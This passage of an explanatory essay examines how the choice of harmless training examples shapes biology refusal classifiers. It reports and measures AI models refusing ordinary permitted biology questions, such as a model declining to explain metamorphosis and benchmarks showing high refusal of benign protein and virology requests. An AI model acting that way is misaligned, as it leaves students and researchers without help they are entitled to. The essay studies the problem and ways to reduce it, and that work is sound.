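# Benign Biology and General-Knowledge Questions as Negative Examples in Training Refusal Classifiers

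## Refusal classifiers and the problem biology poses for them

A refusal classifier is a model, or a layer added to a model, that scores a request to an AI system (or the system's answer) and blocks it when the score is too high. Developers use these classifiers to stop language models from helping people do serious harm, such as making biological weapons. A classifier learns its task from labelled examples, and it can learn the wrong one. If all its dangerous examples were about biology and all its harmless ones were about other subjects, it could learn to block biology questions in general, including a student's harmless question about how natural selection works.

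Refusals that look like this reached the news in July 2026. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected complaints about Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. Users said it would not explain how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly and had flagged a question about mitochondria.

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5 on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It refused 222 (17.4%), while two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4%. Preclinical basic science accounted for 92.3% of Fable 5's refusals but only 45.1% of the questions it answered. Most of the refused questions were not hard. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, by refusal or by error, and 215 of those were answered correctly by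 all three other models.

These refusals cannot all be attributed to bad training examples. Okonkwo and colleagues tested the model from outside and say that they cannot identify the cause. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A classifier may refuse harmless biology questions because its developers chose to block a broad range of queries, or because it failed to learn the boundary they intended. A student who is refused cannot tell which is the reason. The two problems need different fixes, and better training examples mainly help with the second.

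### The forms a refusal classifier takes

The most familiar form is a separate language model fine-tuned (trained further) solely to detect harmful content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built two of these to guard Anthropic's Claude models. The input classifier reads the whole request. The output classifier reads only the answer and scores it again at every token (a word or piece of a word). Each score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, based on the part written so far. If a score passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

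To train the output classifier, Sharma and colleagues gave every opening portion of an example answer the same label as the full answer, so that the classifier learned to predict from a partial answer whether the full one would be harmful. This is a sensible way to stop harmful content before the user sees it, but it is harder to apply in biology, where a dangerous answer and a textbook answer may well begin with the same paragraph of background.

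Running a second model costs money: the improved version of this system added 23.7% to the computation. A probe is much cheaper. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers, which researchers call activations, and a probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on them. If h is the list of activations, a linear probe computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

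where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The guarded model has computed h anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the bill.

A probe's performance depends a good deal on which activations it uses. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested several probes on requests for information about biological weapons, using only the request and not the answer. A probe that averaged activations over the whole request did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the comparison, since averaging can hide a short dangerous passage in a long text. Another probe scored each token, smoothed the scores with a running average and kept the highest value. It did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

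The same researchers also tried a method between a probe and a separate model. They branched off from the guarded model near its end and retrained only the final layer for classification. This slightly outperformed a separate classifier a quarter of the guarded model's size. They had not tested either method against attackers targeting it, so the comparison measures detection on a fixed set of examples and not robustness to attack.

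Finally, the guarded model may refuse without any added classifier. Developers train it on requests it should decline, and it learns to refuse based on the request and what it has written so far. This trained habit is not strictly a classifier, but it also comes from labelled examples and can go wrong in the same way, so evidence about one helps in understanding the other. The habit alone is often too weak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the work by Sharma and colleagues, reports a test with 10,000 synthetic prompts designed to get past safeguards. Claude alone blocked 14%, and Claude with the two classifiers blocked over 95%.

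A user can rarely tell which of these caused a refusal. Okonkwo and colleagues found a hint in one set of 305 refused questions. For 266 of them, the system returned no text, which suggests that it blocked the question before the model wrote anything. For the other 39, the model had written substantial clinical reasoning, which the system still blocked.

### The vocabulary of right and wrong refusals

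A refusal classifier is trained on examples labelled positive if they should be refused, such as a request for help with a biological weapon, and negative if they should be answered, such as a question about how vaccines work. Anthropic illustrates the difference with recipes for mustard, which its rules allow, and recipes for mustard gas, which they forbid. Training adjusts the classifier so that it gives positives high scores and negatives low scores.

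The threshold is the score above which the classifier blocks a request. With a threshold of 0.8, a request that scores 0.85 gets a refusal and one that scores 0.6 gets an answer. Developers can change the threshold without retraining the classifier.

A refusal classifier is measured by its false-positive rate and its recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it refuses, so a classifier that refuses 30 out of 1,000 has a rate of 3%. Recall is the share of hazardous requests it catches, so a classifier that catches 45 out of 50 has a recall of 90%. The two numbers need to be read together, since a classifier that refuses everything has perfect recall.

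A newer version of a model can refuse many more harmless requests without refusing more of the risky ones. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 19 models protein-design requests, some about harmless human proteins and others about dual-use targets, where the same knowledge can serve legitimate work or cause harm. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 100% of the dual-use requests and 32.9% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 100% and 76.6%, respectively. Recall was already at its maximum on this test, so nearly all of the additional refusals were of legitimate requests. The term "recall" is somewhat loose here, because even the dual-use requests came with a research purpose, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a model should refuse them.

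Over-refusal means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse to explain how antibiotics kill bacteria because "kill" and "bacteria" appear in the same sentence. The problem is not limited to biology, and Weidener and colleagues describe two benchmarks that measure it. XSTest, a set of 250 hand-written safe prompts, showed that models refused clearly safe requests that looked unsafe on the surface. OR-Bench used 80,000 prompts and found that, across 32 models, stronger safety alignment tended to go with more over-refusal.

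A shortcut is a cue that separates the training classes but is not the property the label stands for. If every positive example names an organism in Latin and no negative example does, Latin names are a shortcut, and the classifier may refuse a question about *Homo sapiens*. The topic of biology can also be a shortcut.

Shortcuts are one of several causes of over-refusal, and the cause determines whether changing the threshold will help. If the threshold is merely too low, raising it will let through many harmless requests with a modest loss of recall. But if the classifier is scoring the subject of a request, harmless and hazardous biology will get similar scores, and no threshold will separate them well.

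### Why biology is hard to separate

Dangerous requests in biology often share their vocabulary, organisms and methods with ordinary ones, whereas in many other subjects the two look different. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Its other example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A description of the laboratory work would not reveal that the purpose was medical. Someone with bad intentions can also present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

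Weidener and colleagues built their benchmark around this difficulty. Each of its 47 sets contains three requests for the same task, each with a different target protein. The first target is a human protein with no biosecurity flag. The second comes from a pathogen that needs high containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. The third is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. The researchers checked that the three groups did not differ significantly in length and that no technical keyword occurred in only one group, so a model that lacks knowledge about the target has few other clues to tell the groups apart.

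Refusal rates on the harmless requests ranged from 0% for several models to 91.5% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Kimi refused 95.3% of the dual-use requests, so the identity of the target made almost no difference to whether it refused. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the harmless requests and 81.7% of the dual-use ones. So models can learn to tell the two kinds of request apart, at least for requests as regular as these.

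Refusal rates also varied by task. When the targets were harmless human proteins, the four Claude models in the study refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. A policy might have a reason to treat design more strictly than prediction, but an 83.6% refusal rate on unflagged proteins suggests that refusals depended much more on the task than on the target.

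Benign and hazardous biology questions also overlap inside the models. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) compares ordinary virology questions with those in WMDP-Bio, the biosecurity part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which uses multiple-choice questions to approximate hazardous knowledge. In both models it examines, the main axis of variation among the questions runs almost exactly from the average virology question to the average WMDP-Bio question, so it can be read as a scale from benign to hazardous. Yet 43% of the virology questions fall inside the region that holds 90% of WMDP-Bio. When the researchers trained a model to refuse in the usual way, its refusal boundary ran through this overlap, leaving harmless questions on the refusal side.

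*Mark, Don't Erase* gives a reason to think a classifier could do better. Its second method trained the model to answer the hazardous questions when a special marker was present and to refuse them when it was absent. To do both, the model has to represent the answer a question calls for, and the refusal draws on that same representation. Among questions at the same point on the scale, the model then refused as many as 100% of WMDP-Bio questions but at most about a third of virology questions, even those closest to WMDP-Bio. A third is still a lot of wrongful refusals, but the two kinds of question were more separable than their positions on the scale implied, and ordinary refusal training did not make full use of that difference.

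Almost everyone who asks about biology has a legitimate reason, and Cunningham and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that harmful requests are a negligible fraction of real traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is hazardous, and that a classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of a million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 hazardous ones and refuse about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its refusals would go to people who meant no harm. This is why Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, and gave the low end of that range as much weight as the high end.

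A classifier's false-positive rate across all traffic can be low even when it refuses many harmless biology questions. If biology makes up 2% of what people ask, a classifier could refuse half of all harmless biology questions and nothing else, and its overall false-positive rate would still be about 1%.

Developers cannot simply loosen the classifier to reduce false positives. Anthropic accepted a high number of false positives at Fable 5's launch because it judged that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. If recall has to stay high, developers need to make the classifier better at distinguishing benign biology from dangerous biology, which depends heavily on its training examples.

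### Near and distant negatives

Negative examples determine what a refusal classifier learns at least as much as positive examples do, although the positives understandably get most of the attention because they describe what the classifier is for. Cunningham and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. The roughly 35,000 harmless prompts had to represent nearly everything that people ask an AI model.

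Near negatives are harmless prompts from the same subject as the positives, such as ordinary virology questions, while distant negatives come from other subjects, such as history or economics. Distant negatives are plentiful, and people rarely dispute their labels. Near negatives take more work because someone who knows the field has to check that each one is harmless, and a mistake trains the classifier to let a hazardous request through.

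A developer could quickly build a labelled training set from public benchmarks, with WMDP-Bio as the positives and a random sample of MMLU as the negatives. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice benchmark of 57 academic and professional subjects, so most of the negatives would have little to do with biology. A classifier trained this way might score very well on held-out questions from the same two benchmarks and still flag a student's harmless question about natural selection. Which harmless examples does a classifier need in training to learn to detect dangerous questions rather than biology questions in general?

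## How a classifier comes to learn the subject instead of the danger

A classifier in training gets requests and labels, but no reasons for the labels. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that positives score higher and negatives score lower. Any cue that helps with this gains weight, even if it has nothing to do with danger. If every positive is about biology and every negative is about something else, the rules "refuse biology" and "refuse dangerous requests" both fit the training examples perfectly, and nothing in the examples favours the one the developer wanted.

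*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but it dropped to random guessing once location no longer matched shape, because it had learned where the objects were. A rule based on shape would have worked just as well in training, and so would a rule that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on new pictures from the same source cannot show which rule a network uses, because all three rules give the right answers on them.

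A classifier could also get an excellent score on held-out questions from WMDP-Bio and MMLU whether it had learned to detect danger or biology.

The shortcut can also be something nobody thought to look for. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate, which let it make reasonably good predictions without learning much about pneumonia.

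When the subject and the danger both fit the training labels, a classifier learns the subject instead, probably because the subject is easier to detect. Many of the words in a biology question mark it as biology, while the danger may depend on a single detail.

### A worked example with three features

Suppose a classifier sees only three features of a request: its subject, its academic level and its hazard. Biology scores 3 for subject, expert material scores 2 for level, and hazardous material scores 1 for hazard. Otherwise, each feature scores 0. The numbers represent how strongly each feature shows up in the text, not how much it matters. A hazardous expert request in biology is (3, 2, 1), and an everyday question about another subject is (0, 0, 0).

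The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant called the bias. It refuses if the total is above zero. Many sets of weights would separate the two examples, so the training method needs some way to choose. A maximum-margin classifier, also known as a support vector machine, uses the weights that leave the widest possible gap between positives and negatives. For one positive p and one negative n, the weights are

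w = 2(p − n) / ‖p − n‖²

where ‖p − n‖ is the distance between the two points. The bias takes whatever value makes p score +1 and n score −1.

When the only negative example is the distant one, (0, 0, 0), the weights are 2(3, 2, 1)/14, or about (0.43, 0.29, 0.14), and the bias is −1. Subject gets three times the weight of hazard because it differs three times as much between the two examples. The classifier therefore refuses both a school biology question, (3, 0, 0), which scores +0.29, and a harmless expert question, (3, 2, 0), which scores +0.86.

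Adding the school question to the training set as a negative changes the weights to (0, 0.8, 0.4), because it is closer to the positive than the everyday question is. Subject no longer counts, since the positive and the school question are both about biology. But the harmless expert question still scores +0.6, because the classifier has learned to refuse advanced biology instead of all biology.

Adding the harmless expert question as a negative removes that rule too. The weights become (0, 0, 2), and both harmless questions score −1. Only hazard keeps a nonzero weight, because it is the only feature that separates the positive from all the negatives.

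The table gives the scores at each stage, along with those of a hazardous biology request in plain language, (3, 0, 1), that was not in the training data. The bias is −1 throughout.

| Negatives used in training | Weights (subject, level, hazard) | School biology | Harmless expert biology | Hazardous request in plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday question only | (0.43, 0.29, 0.14) | +0.29 | +0.86 | +0.43 |
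| Plus school biology | (0, 0.8, 0.4) | −1 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Plus harmless expert biology | (0, 0, 2) | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column shows that a false rule can also hurt recall. With only the everyday question as a negative, the classifier scores the plain hazardous request lower than the harmless expert question, so no threshold could refuse the first and answer the second. Adding school biology stops wrongful refusals of schoolchildren but makes recall worse, because the classifier also starts to answer dangerous requests that don't sound advanced. A developer who added only easy biology questions and measured only wrongful refusals would see an improvement and miss the lost recall.

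In this example, the harmless expert question would have been enough by itself, since training on it gives the weights (0, 0, 2) with or without the school question. The most useful negative is the harmless one that has the most in common with the positive.

Even without near negatives, the correct rule, with weights (0, 0, 2), separates the hazardous request from the everyday question. But it leaves a gap of only 1 between them, while the weights that training produced leave a gap of about 3.7. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports the same effect in a linear task. One feature determines the label perfectly and the shortcut adds no information, yet ordinary training produces a model that depends more on the shortcut than on that feature, because training favours a wide margin.

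The paper's remedy is to change the training objective so that examples end up about equally far from the boundary instead of as far as possible. This reduced shortcut learning on a variety of image and language tasks, but it probably cannot replace near negatives. In the worked example, with only the everyday question as a negative, both the false rule and the correct one put the two training examples at exactly +1 and −1, so training for equal distances does not favor either rule. The training data need at least some examples in which the subject or the danger appears without the other.

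### What the example leaves out

The example gives the classifier a clean number for hazard, which a real request doesn't include. A refusal classifier has to infer the hazard from the text or from a language model's activations, and the hazard may depend on a combination of details that are harmless separately. If the classifier cannot detect that combination, training on near negatives will stop it from using the subject as a shortcut without giving it a better signal, and recall will fall.

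A single example also has far more influence here than it would in practice, since one added question was enough to overturn the weights. In a real training set, a few dozen near negatives among tens of thousands of distant ones might change very little. Labels are also sometimes wrong, and a hazardous request mislabelled as a near negative would teach the classifier to give less weight to the feature it needs.

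Distant negatives become useful when requests have more features than in the example, where removing the everyday question from the final training set would change nothing. Suppose requests can also contain talk of weapons, which scores 2 when present, and that the hazardous request contains it but the harmless biology questions do not. A classifier trained with only those biology questions as negatives would give talk of weapons twice the weight of hazard. It would then refuse a history question about gas attacks in the First World War, which would score +0.6 despite containing no biology and no hazard.

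Adding the history question as a negative fixes that mistake but makes the classifier rely on the subject again. The combination of biology and weapons now separates the classes well, so a harmless expert question about defending against biological weapons scores about +0.5. The developer has to add that question as a negative too so that only hazard separates the classes.

Real traffic contains far more kinds of request than this, most of them unrelated to biology. A classifier trained without examples of poetry, tax law or computer code may score them unpredictably. Distant negatives can supply those examples, but only if they are varied, because a thousand more everyday questions with no mention of weapons would not have helped with the history question.

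### Hard negatives and edited examples

Researchers have known for decades that easy negatives are not enough, and some of the earliest work was on detecting faces in images. In *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, Sung and Poggio (1994) trained a detector on 47,316 small image patches, of which 4,150 showed faces. Collecting faces was fairly straightforward, but a non-face can be anything, so nobody can collect a representative sample. Sung and Poggio therefore trained the detector, ran it on images, added the patches it wrongly reported as faces to the negative examples, and trained it again.

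*Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, which followed their method, started with negatives that looked nothing like faces. Its initial "non-face" examples were 1,000 images of random pixels, and it added more realistic negatives as training went on.

This approach later became known as hard-negative mining. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, trace its history and explain that object detection needed it because some detectors faced as many as 100,000 background regions for every object. They also note a proof that, for support vector machines, a form of the procedure reaches the same solution as training on the entire dataset. The worked example suggests why, since the easy negatives had no influence on the weights once a harder one was present.

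Choosing negatives by closeness alone can miss difficult examples, as Shrivastava and colleagues found in their experiments. The detector they started from used only background regions that partly overlapped an object, assuming those would be the confusing ones. They dropped that rule and instead selected whichever regions the detector currently handled worst, which improved the standard accuracy score by 2.4 points on one network. The old rule had left out some rare but difficult regions, much as a training set made only of biology questions would leave out the history question about gas attacks.

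A developer of a refusal classifier can do something similar by running it on harmless requests and adding the ones it blocks to the training set. This finds only the mistakes the classifier makes on those requests, so a collection with little biology will reveal few biology mistakes. Mistakes are also harder to recognize than in face detection. Anyone can see that a patch of wallpaper is not a face, but when a classifier blocks a virology question, someone who knows virology has to decide whether it was a mistake.

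Another way to get hard negatives is to write them. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that an unfavourable review became favourable, or the reverse, without unnecessary changes. The two versions share their genre and most of their wording, so neither can predict the label across the pair. In the original reviews, genre was a shortcut that helped to predict the verdict, although a film is not bad because of its genre. The subject of a request for information plays roughly the same role when a classifier judges whether the request is dangerous.

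One network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of edited ones. After training on both kinds, it classified 81.7% of the original reviews and 92.0% of the edited ones correctly. BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, did better on the edited reviews. But on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, BERT also lost more than 30 points on edited sentences. Pretraining reduces the problem in some cases, but not reliably.

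Workers took about five minutes to edit each review, and Kaushik and colleagues paid them $0.65 per review. Equivalent pairs in biosecurity would cost far more because few crowd workers could judge which small change makes a request safe.

The same kind of editing can also produce a test. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) edited test examples slightly, usually in ways that changed the correct answer. They made these groups of edited examples, which they call contrast sets, for ten datasets. Models did worse on the edited examples than on the originals, by up to 25%. RefusalBench uses much the same idea in its matched requests about harmless and dual-use proteins.

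Contrast sets take fairly little effort when experts on the dataset write them. For many of the datasets, around 1,000 examples took about a week of one person's work. Gardner and colleagues kept the sets out of training because a model could learn new shortcuts from the edits. They also warn that a contrast set can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but cannot prove that it is right, since no set covers every possible change.

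Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, later found that training on edited pairs can make a classifier worse as well as better. If several features determine the label but the editors change only one, the others appear with both labels, just as a shortcut would, and the classifier learns to give them too little weight. In a simplified linear model, they show that this can make a classifier worse than one trained without the edited data. Under their assumptions, this happens when the edited features account for less than about 77% of the useful signal.

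The researchers found a similar pattern in a real language model, again on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on pairs whose edits only inserted words was 79.3% accurate on other insertions, but 55.0% accurate on edits that changed a negation. A model trained on a similar number of ordinary examples was 69.3% accurate on those negation edits. Accuracy on a different dataset rose as the researchers mixed more types of edit into the training data, even when they kept the total number of examples fixed.

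A refusal classifier's training data should include near negatives written in different ways. The quickest way to write one is probably to take a hazardous request and swap the dangerous organism for a harmless one. But a classifier trained on such pairs may learn to look only at the organism and ignore what the person wants to do with it. Each kind of near negative in the worked example removed a false rule, but a narrow set of edited pairs can also create one. Some pairs should therefore keep the organism and change the task, and others should change the amount of practical detail.

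### What probes learned from distant negatives

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this kind of shortcut learning in probes used as safety classifiers to detect malicious requests. They used seven public collections of malicious prompts, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and four of harmless ones. Two of the harmless collections, Alpaca and Dolly, contain general instructions, and the other two contain factual questions. None of the four was designed as a harmless counterpart to the malicious prompts, so most of the negatives were distant from those prompts.

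Wang and colleagues trained each probe, a support vector machine like the classifier in the worked example, on the activations of an open model from the Gemma, Llama or Qwen family. Each time they combined one malicious and one harmless collection of prompts and held back 20% for testing, the probe's accuracy was above 98%.

They then gave the same task to naive Bayes, a far simpler statistical method, which classified the prompts using only counts of n-grams (single words or short runs of words). Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most combinations of datasets. Vocabulary was therefore nearly enough to pass the test, so the probes' high scores are not evidence that they had learned anything deeper, though this does not prove that they relied on vocabulary.

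The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the malicious prompts to be harmless while keeping their grammar and length. A request for help making a weapon might become a request for help making bread. A probe that detected harm should have accepted the rewritten prompts, but accuracy fell by 63 to 91 percentage points. One probe wrongly flagged 92% of the harmless rewrites of JailbreakBench, one of the malicious collections.

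When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites, accuracy rose back to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned how malicious requests are typically phrased. They also found that the probes misclassified 40% to 80% of the safe prompts from XSTest, which include a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. So individual words seem to have mattered as well as phrasing.

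The probes also missed most malicious prompts when the researchers trained them on one malicious collection and tested them on others. Recall ranged from 0% to 30.5% on HarmBench and from 0.4% to 43.4% on AdvBench, while the probes correctly accepted 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. They seem to have classified most unfamiliar phrasing as harmless, which might also explain part of the recovery on paraphrased prompts. Those prompts may have passed because they no longer resembled the malicious training prompts, regardless of their content.

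| Test of the probes | Result |
|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training collections | Over 98% classified correctly |
| Harmless rewrites of malicious prompts | 8% to 37% accepted |
| Paraphrases of the harmless rewrites | 83% to 100% accepted |
| Safe prompts from XSTest | 40% to 80% wrongly flagged |
| Malicious prompts from HarmBench, after training on another collection | 0% to 30.5% caught |

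When Wang and colleagues asked three language models directly whether prompts were safe, each model classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly in each of four collections. The researchers take this to mean that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. They may be right, but they report these direct answers only for the original prompts, on which Naive Bayes also did well, and not for the harmless rewrites, on which the probes did badly.

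They go further and conclude that learning surface patterns is inherent to probing. Changing the model layer or the type of classifier made little difference, which supports their view. But they used the harmless rewrites only for testing, so none of the probes trained on such near negatives. Poor training data could explain the results just as well as a flaw in probing itself.

Near negatives do not always prevent false alarms, though. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that the training data used by Cunningham and colleagues already contained a substantial amount of harmless material from the same field as the dangerous material. The resulting probes still raised false alarms when harmless requests contained sensitive biological terms.

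He and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how a probe combines its scores. The training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe scores one token at a time, and the usual method of combining those scores gives most of the weight to the highest. A few technical terms can therefore get an exchange flagged even when the rest of it is plainly harmless.

Their own probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token stretches, and its training penalises sudden jumps in score on harmless exchanges. The probe raised recall by 35.55% relative to strong existing probes at a false-positive rate of 1%. The harmless examples in one of their two main biology tests came from ordinary chat, so a good result on that test is weak evidence about harmless biology questions. The stretches also overlap, so all eight can come from the same passage, and a single cluster of technical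 terms might still trigger a refusal.

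## How refusal spreads when the benign examples are far from biology

The probes in Wang and colleagues' study learned from many kinds of harmful requests. The closest measured case for biology is *Mark, Don't Erase*, in which researchers at NAVER AI Lab trained language models to refuse hazardous biology questions. The study used no separate classifier, but the models learned to refuse from labelled examples. Few if any of the harmless examples came from advanced biology.

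### Refusal training with distant negatives

The researchers' positive examples were multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from the scientific papers behind WMDP-Bio, each paired with a refusal. The negatives were 3,000 general chat conversations, 1,089 common-sense questions and 3,000 grade-school science questions. Some of the school questions probably touched on simple biology, but the researchers say they shared no knowledge with the research-level tests. With negatives like these, the classifier in the three-feature example refused expert biology.

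The main model, Qwen2.5-14B, answered 79.2% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly before this training and 1.9% afterwards. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model must have refused nearly all of them. But its average score on three groups of MMLU questions (biology, virology and non-STEM subjects) also fell, from 79.7% to 47.9%. In the four other models, the same kind of training lowered this average by 14 to 34 points.

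The average does not isolate the loss from biology. The virology questions are more informative because they are the harmless questions closest to WMDP-Bio in these tests. Qwen refused 97 of the 166 (58%). When the researchers removed the answer options and retrained the model to answer in words, it still refused 48.2% of the virology questions, along with 94.7% of the WMDP-Bio questions, so the multiple-choice format was not the cause.

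To compare methods, the researchers combine safety and usefulness in one score. If W is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, V is accuracy on virology, and W₀ and V₀ are the same accuracies before training, then

safety = 1 − W/W₀

usefulness = V/V₀

score = 2 × safety × usefulness / (safety + usefulness)

A model that refuses everything has perfect safety and no usefulness, so it scores 0. Refusal training averaged 0.42 on Qwen2.5-14B, with a standard deviation of 0.35 across three runs that differed only in random seed. An appendix gives 0.64 for what appears to be the same baseline, so the exact size of the damage is uncertain. The instability might come from the training data. If "refuse biology" and "refuse hazardous biology" both fit the examples, small random differences could determine which rule the model ends up closer to.

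### Where the virology questions lie

The researchers also recorded the model's activations at layer 45 of 48, just before it answered each question. They reduced the 5,120 numbers for each question to two by keeping the two directions in which the questions differed most. In the resulting plot, 43% of the virology questions lie among the WMDP-Bio questions, and the first direction is the scale from benign to hazardous.

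After ordinary refusal training, a question's position along the first direction largely determined whether the model refused it. The model was about equally likely to refuse a virology question and a WMDP-Bio question at the same position, and the chance of refusal rose to 100% for both. The model had learned to refuse whatever resembled the hazardous questions. Chat, common-sense and school science questions could do little to correct this because they were unlikely to resemble the hazardous ones.

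The overlap does not account for all the wrongful refusals, because it covers about 71 questions (43% of 166) and the model refused 97. The two kinds of question may also still be distinguishable, since questions that coincide in a two-dimensional picture may differ in the other 5,118 dimensions.

### Training the answers that the model must refuse

The researchers' remedy, Token Inoculation, adds hazardous examples and leaves the harmless ones unchanged. In the first of its two stages, the researchers continued the model's pretraining on 5,000 of the papers behind WMDP-Bio, mixed with 10,000 Wikipedia documents. They marked the more hazardous sentences in the papers, about 40% of the total, by putting a token that was new to the model in front of each one. A sentence counted as more hazardous if its wording was closer to text about manipulating organisms than to text about patients and public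 health.

In the second stage, they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker, each paired with the correct answer, and on 500 of the same questions without the marker, each paired with a refusal. The harmless examples were the same 7,089 that the baseline used. In deployment the provider leaves the marker out, so the model refuses hazardous questions.

With this method, Qwen2.5-14B scored 17.9% on WMDP-Bio and 74.2% on the MMLU average, and it refused 33 of the 166 virology questions instead of 97. The combined score was 0.83, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. The model lost some safety in exchange, since plain refusal training had lowered its WMDP-Bio score to 1.9%.

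The refusals still spread into ordinary biology. The researchers measured refusal rates for three models in a chat format, with the marker absent:

| Questions | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1-8B | Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 86.3% | 78.1% | 85.0% |
| MMLU virology | 25.3% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| MMLU biology | 20.4% | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| MMLU non-STEM subjects | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The models almost never refused questions from subjects outside science, but they refused between an eighth and a fifth of general biology questions. Refusing a fifth would be a serious fault in a product for students. The remaining mistakes are concentrated in biology, where the training data had the fewest harmless examples and near negatives would be most likely to help.

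Token Inoculation is evidence that near negatives aren't the only way to make refusal selective. It adds none, and the rule "refuse biology unless the marker is present" fits all its training examples, yet virology refusals fell by about two thirds. The researchers attribute the drop to the model's knowledge of the hazardous answers, which its refusals draw on.

They tested this explanation with a randomised experiment. Starting from one pretrained checkpoint, they varied the share of marked questions that came with a correct answer, from 30% to 100% in five steps, and trained five models at each step. The harmless examples and the refusals stayed the same. For each model they measured how much hazardous knowledge it showed when the marker was present, and how selective its refusals were:

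selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on MMLU / refusal rate on WMDP-Bio)

Selectivity is 0 for a model that refuses hazardous and benign questions equally often, and 1 for a model that refuses only the hazardous ones. Across 24 models, those that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be more selective (Spearman correlation 0.54).

This is moderate evidence for the explanation. The researchers dropped one of the 25 models because its refusal rates fell outside limits they had set. Excluding a run by its outcome can bias a result, though one run is unlikely to matter much. A bigger concern is that they randomised the share of correct answers but correlated selectivity with each model's final knowledge, which other differences between runs could also affect. In a version with longer written answers and 15 models, selectivity had a correlation of 0.68 with measured knowledge and 0.52 with the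 randomised share, and the second only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). Wrong answers may also damage a model in ways largely unrelated to hazardous knowledge, and this damage could make its refusals less precise.

The experiment did not test probes, and its lesson for someone building a separate refusal classifier is indirect, because a probe does not produce answers that could be trained. But a probe depends on the guarded model's activations, which may give it a better signal if the model knows the hazardous material well.

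The researchers used near negatives when they applied the method to cybersecurity. They added 1,500 harmless questions about defending computers and 1,479 others from the same field, because they considered harmless security knowledge closer to the hazardous material and prone to over-refusal. They give no results for a cybersecurity model trained without these questions, so the effect of adding them is unknown.

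### The same pattern in unlearning

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. It needs a forget set of text containing the knowledge to remove and a retain set containing knowledge to keep. The retain set serves much the same purpose as the negative examples used to train a refusal classifier. Within the retain set, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes between a "neighbor set" of related material and a "world set" of general knowledge.

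Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced an unlearning method called CUT along with the benchmark. It minimises

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward those of a novice. The method finds this direction by comparing activations from a prompt that describes the model as a novice in a hazardous topic with activations from one that describes it as an expert. The retain loss penalises any change in activations on harmless text, and α sets the weight of that penalty.

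Li and colleagues applied CUT to two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, with these results:

| Accuracy | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
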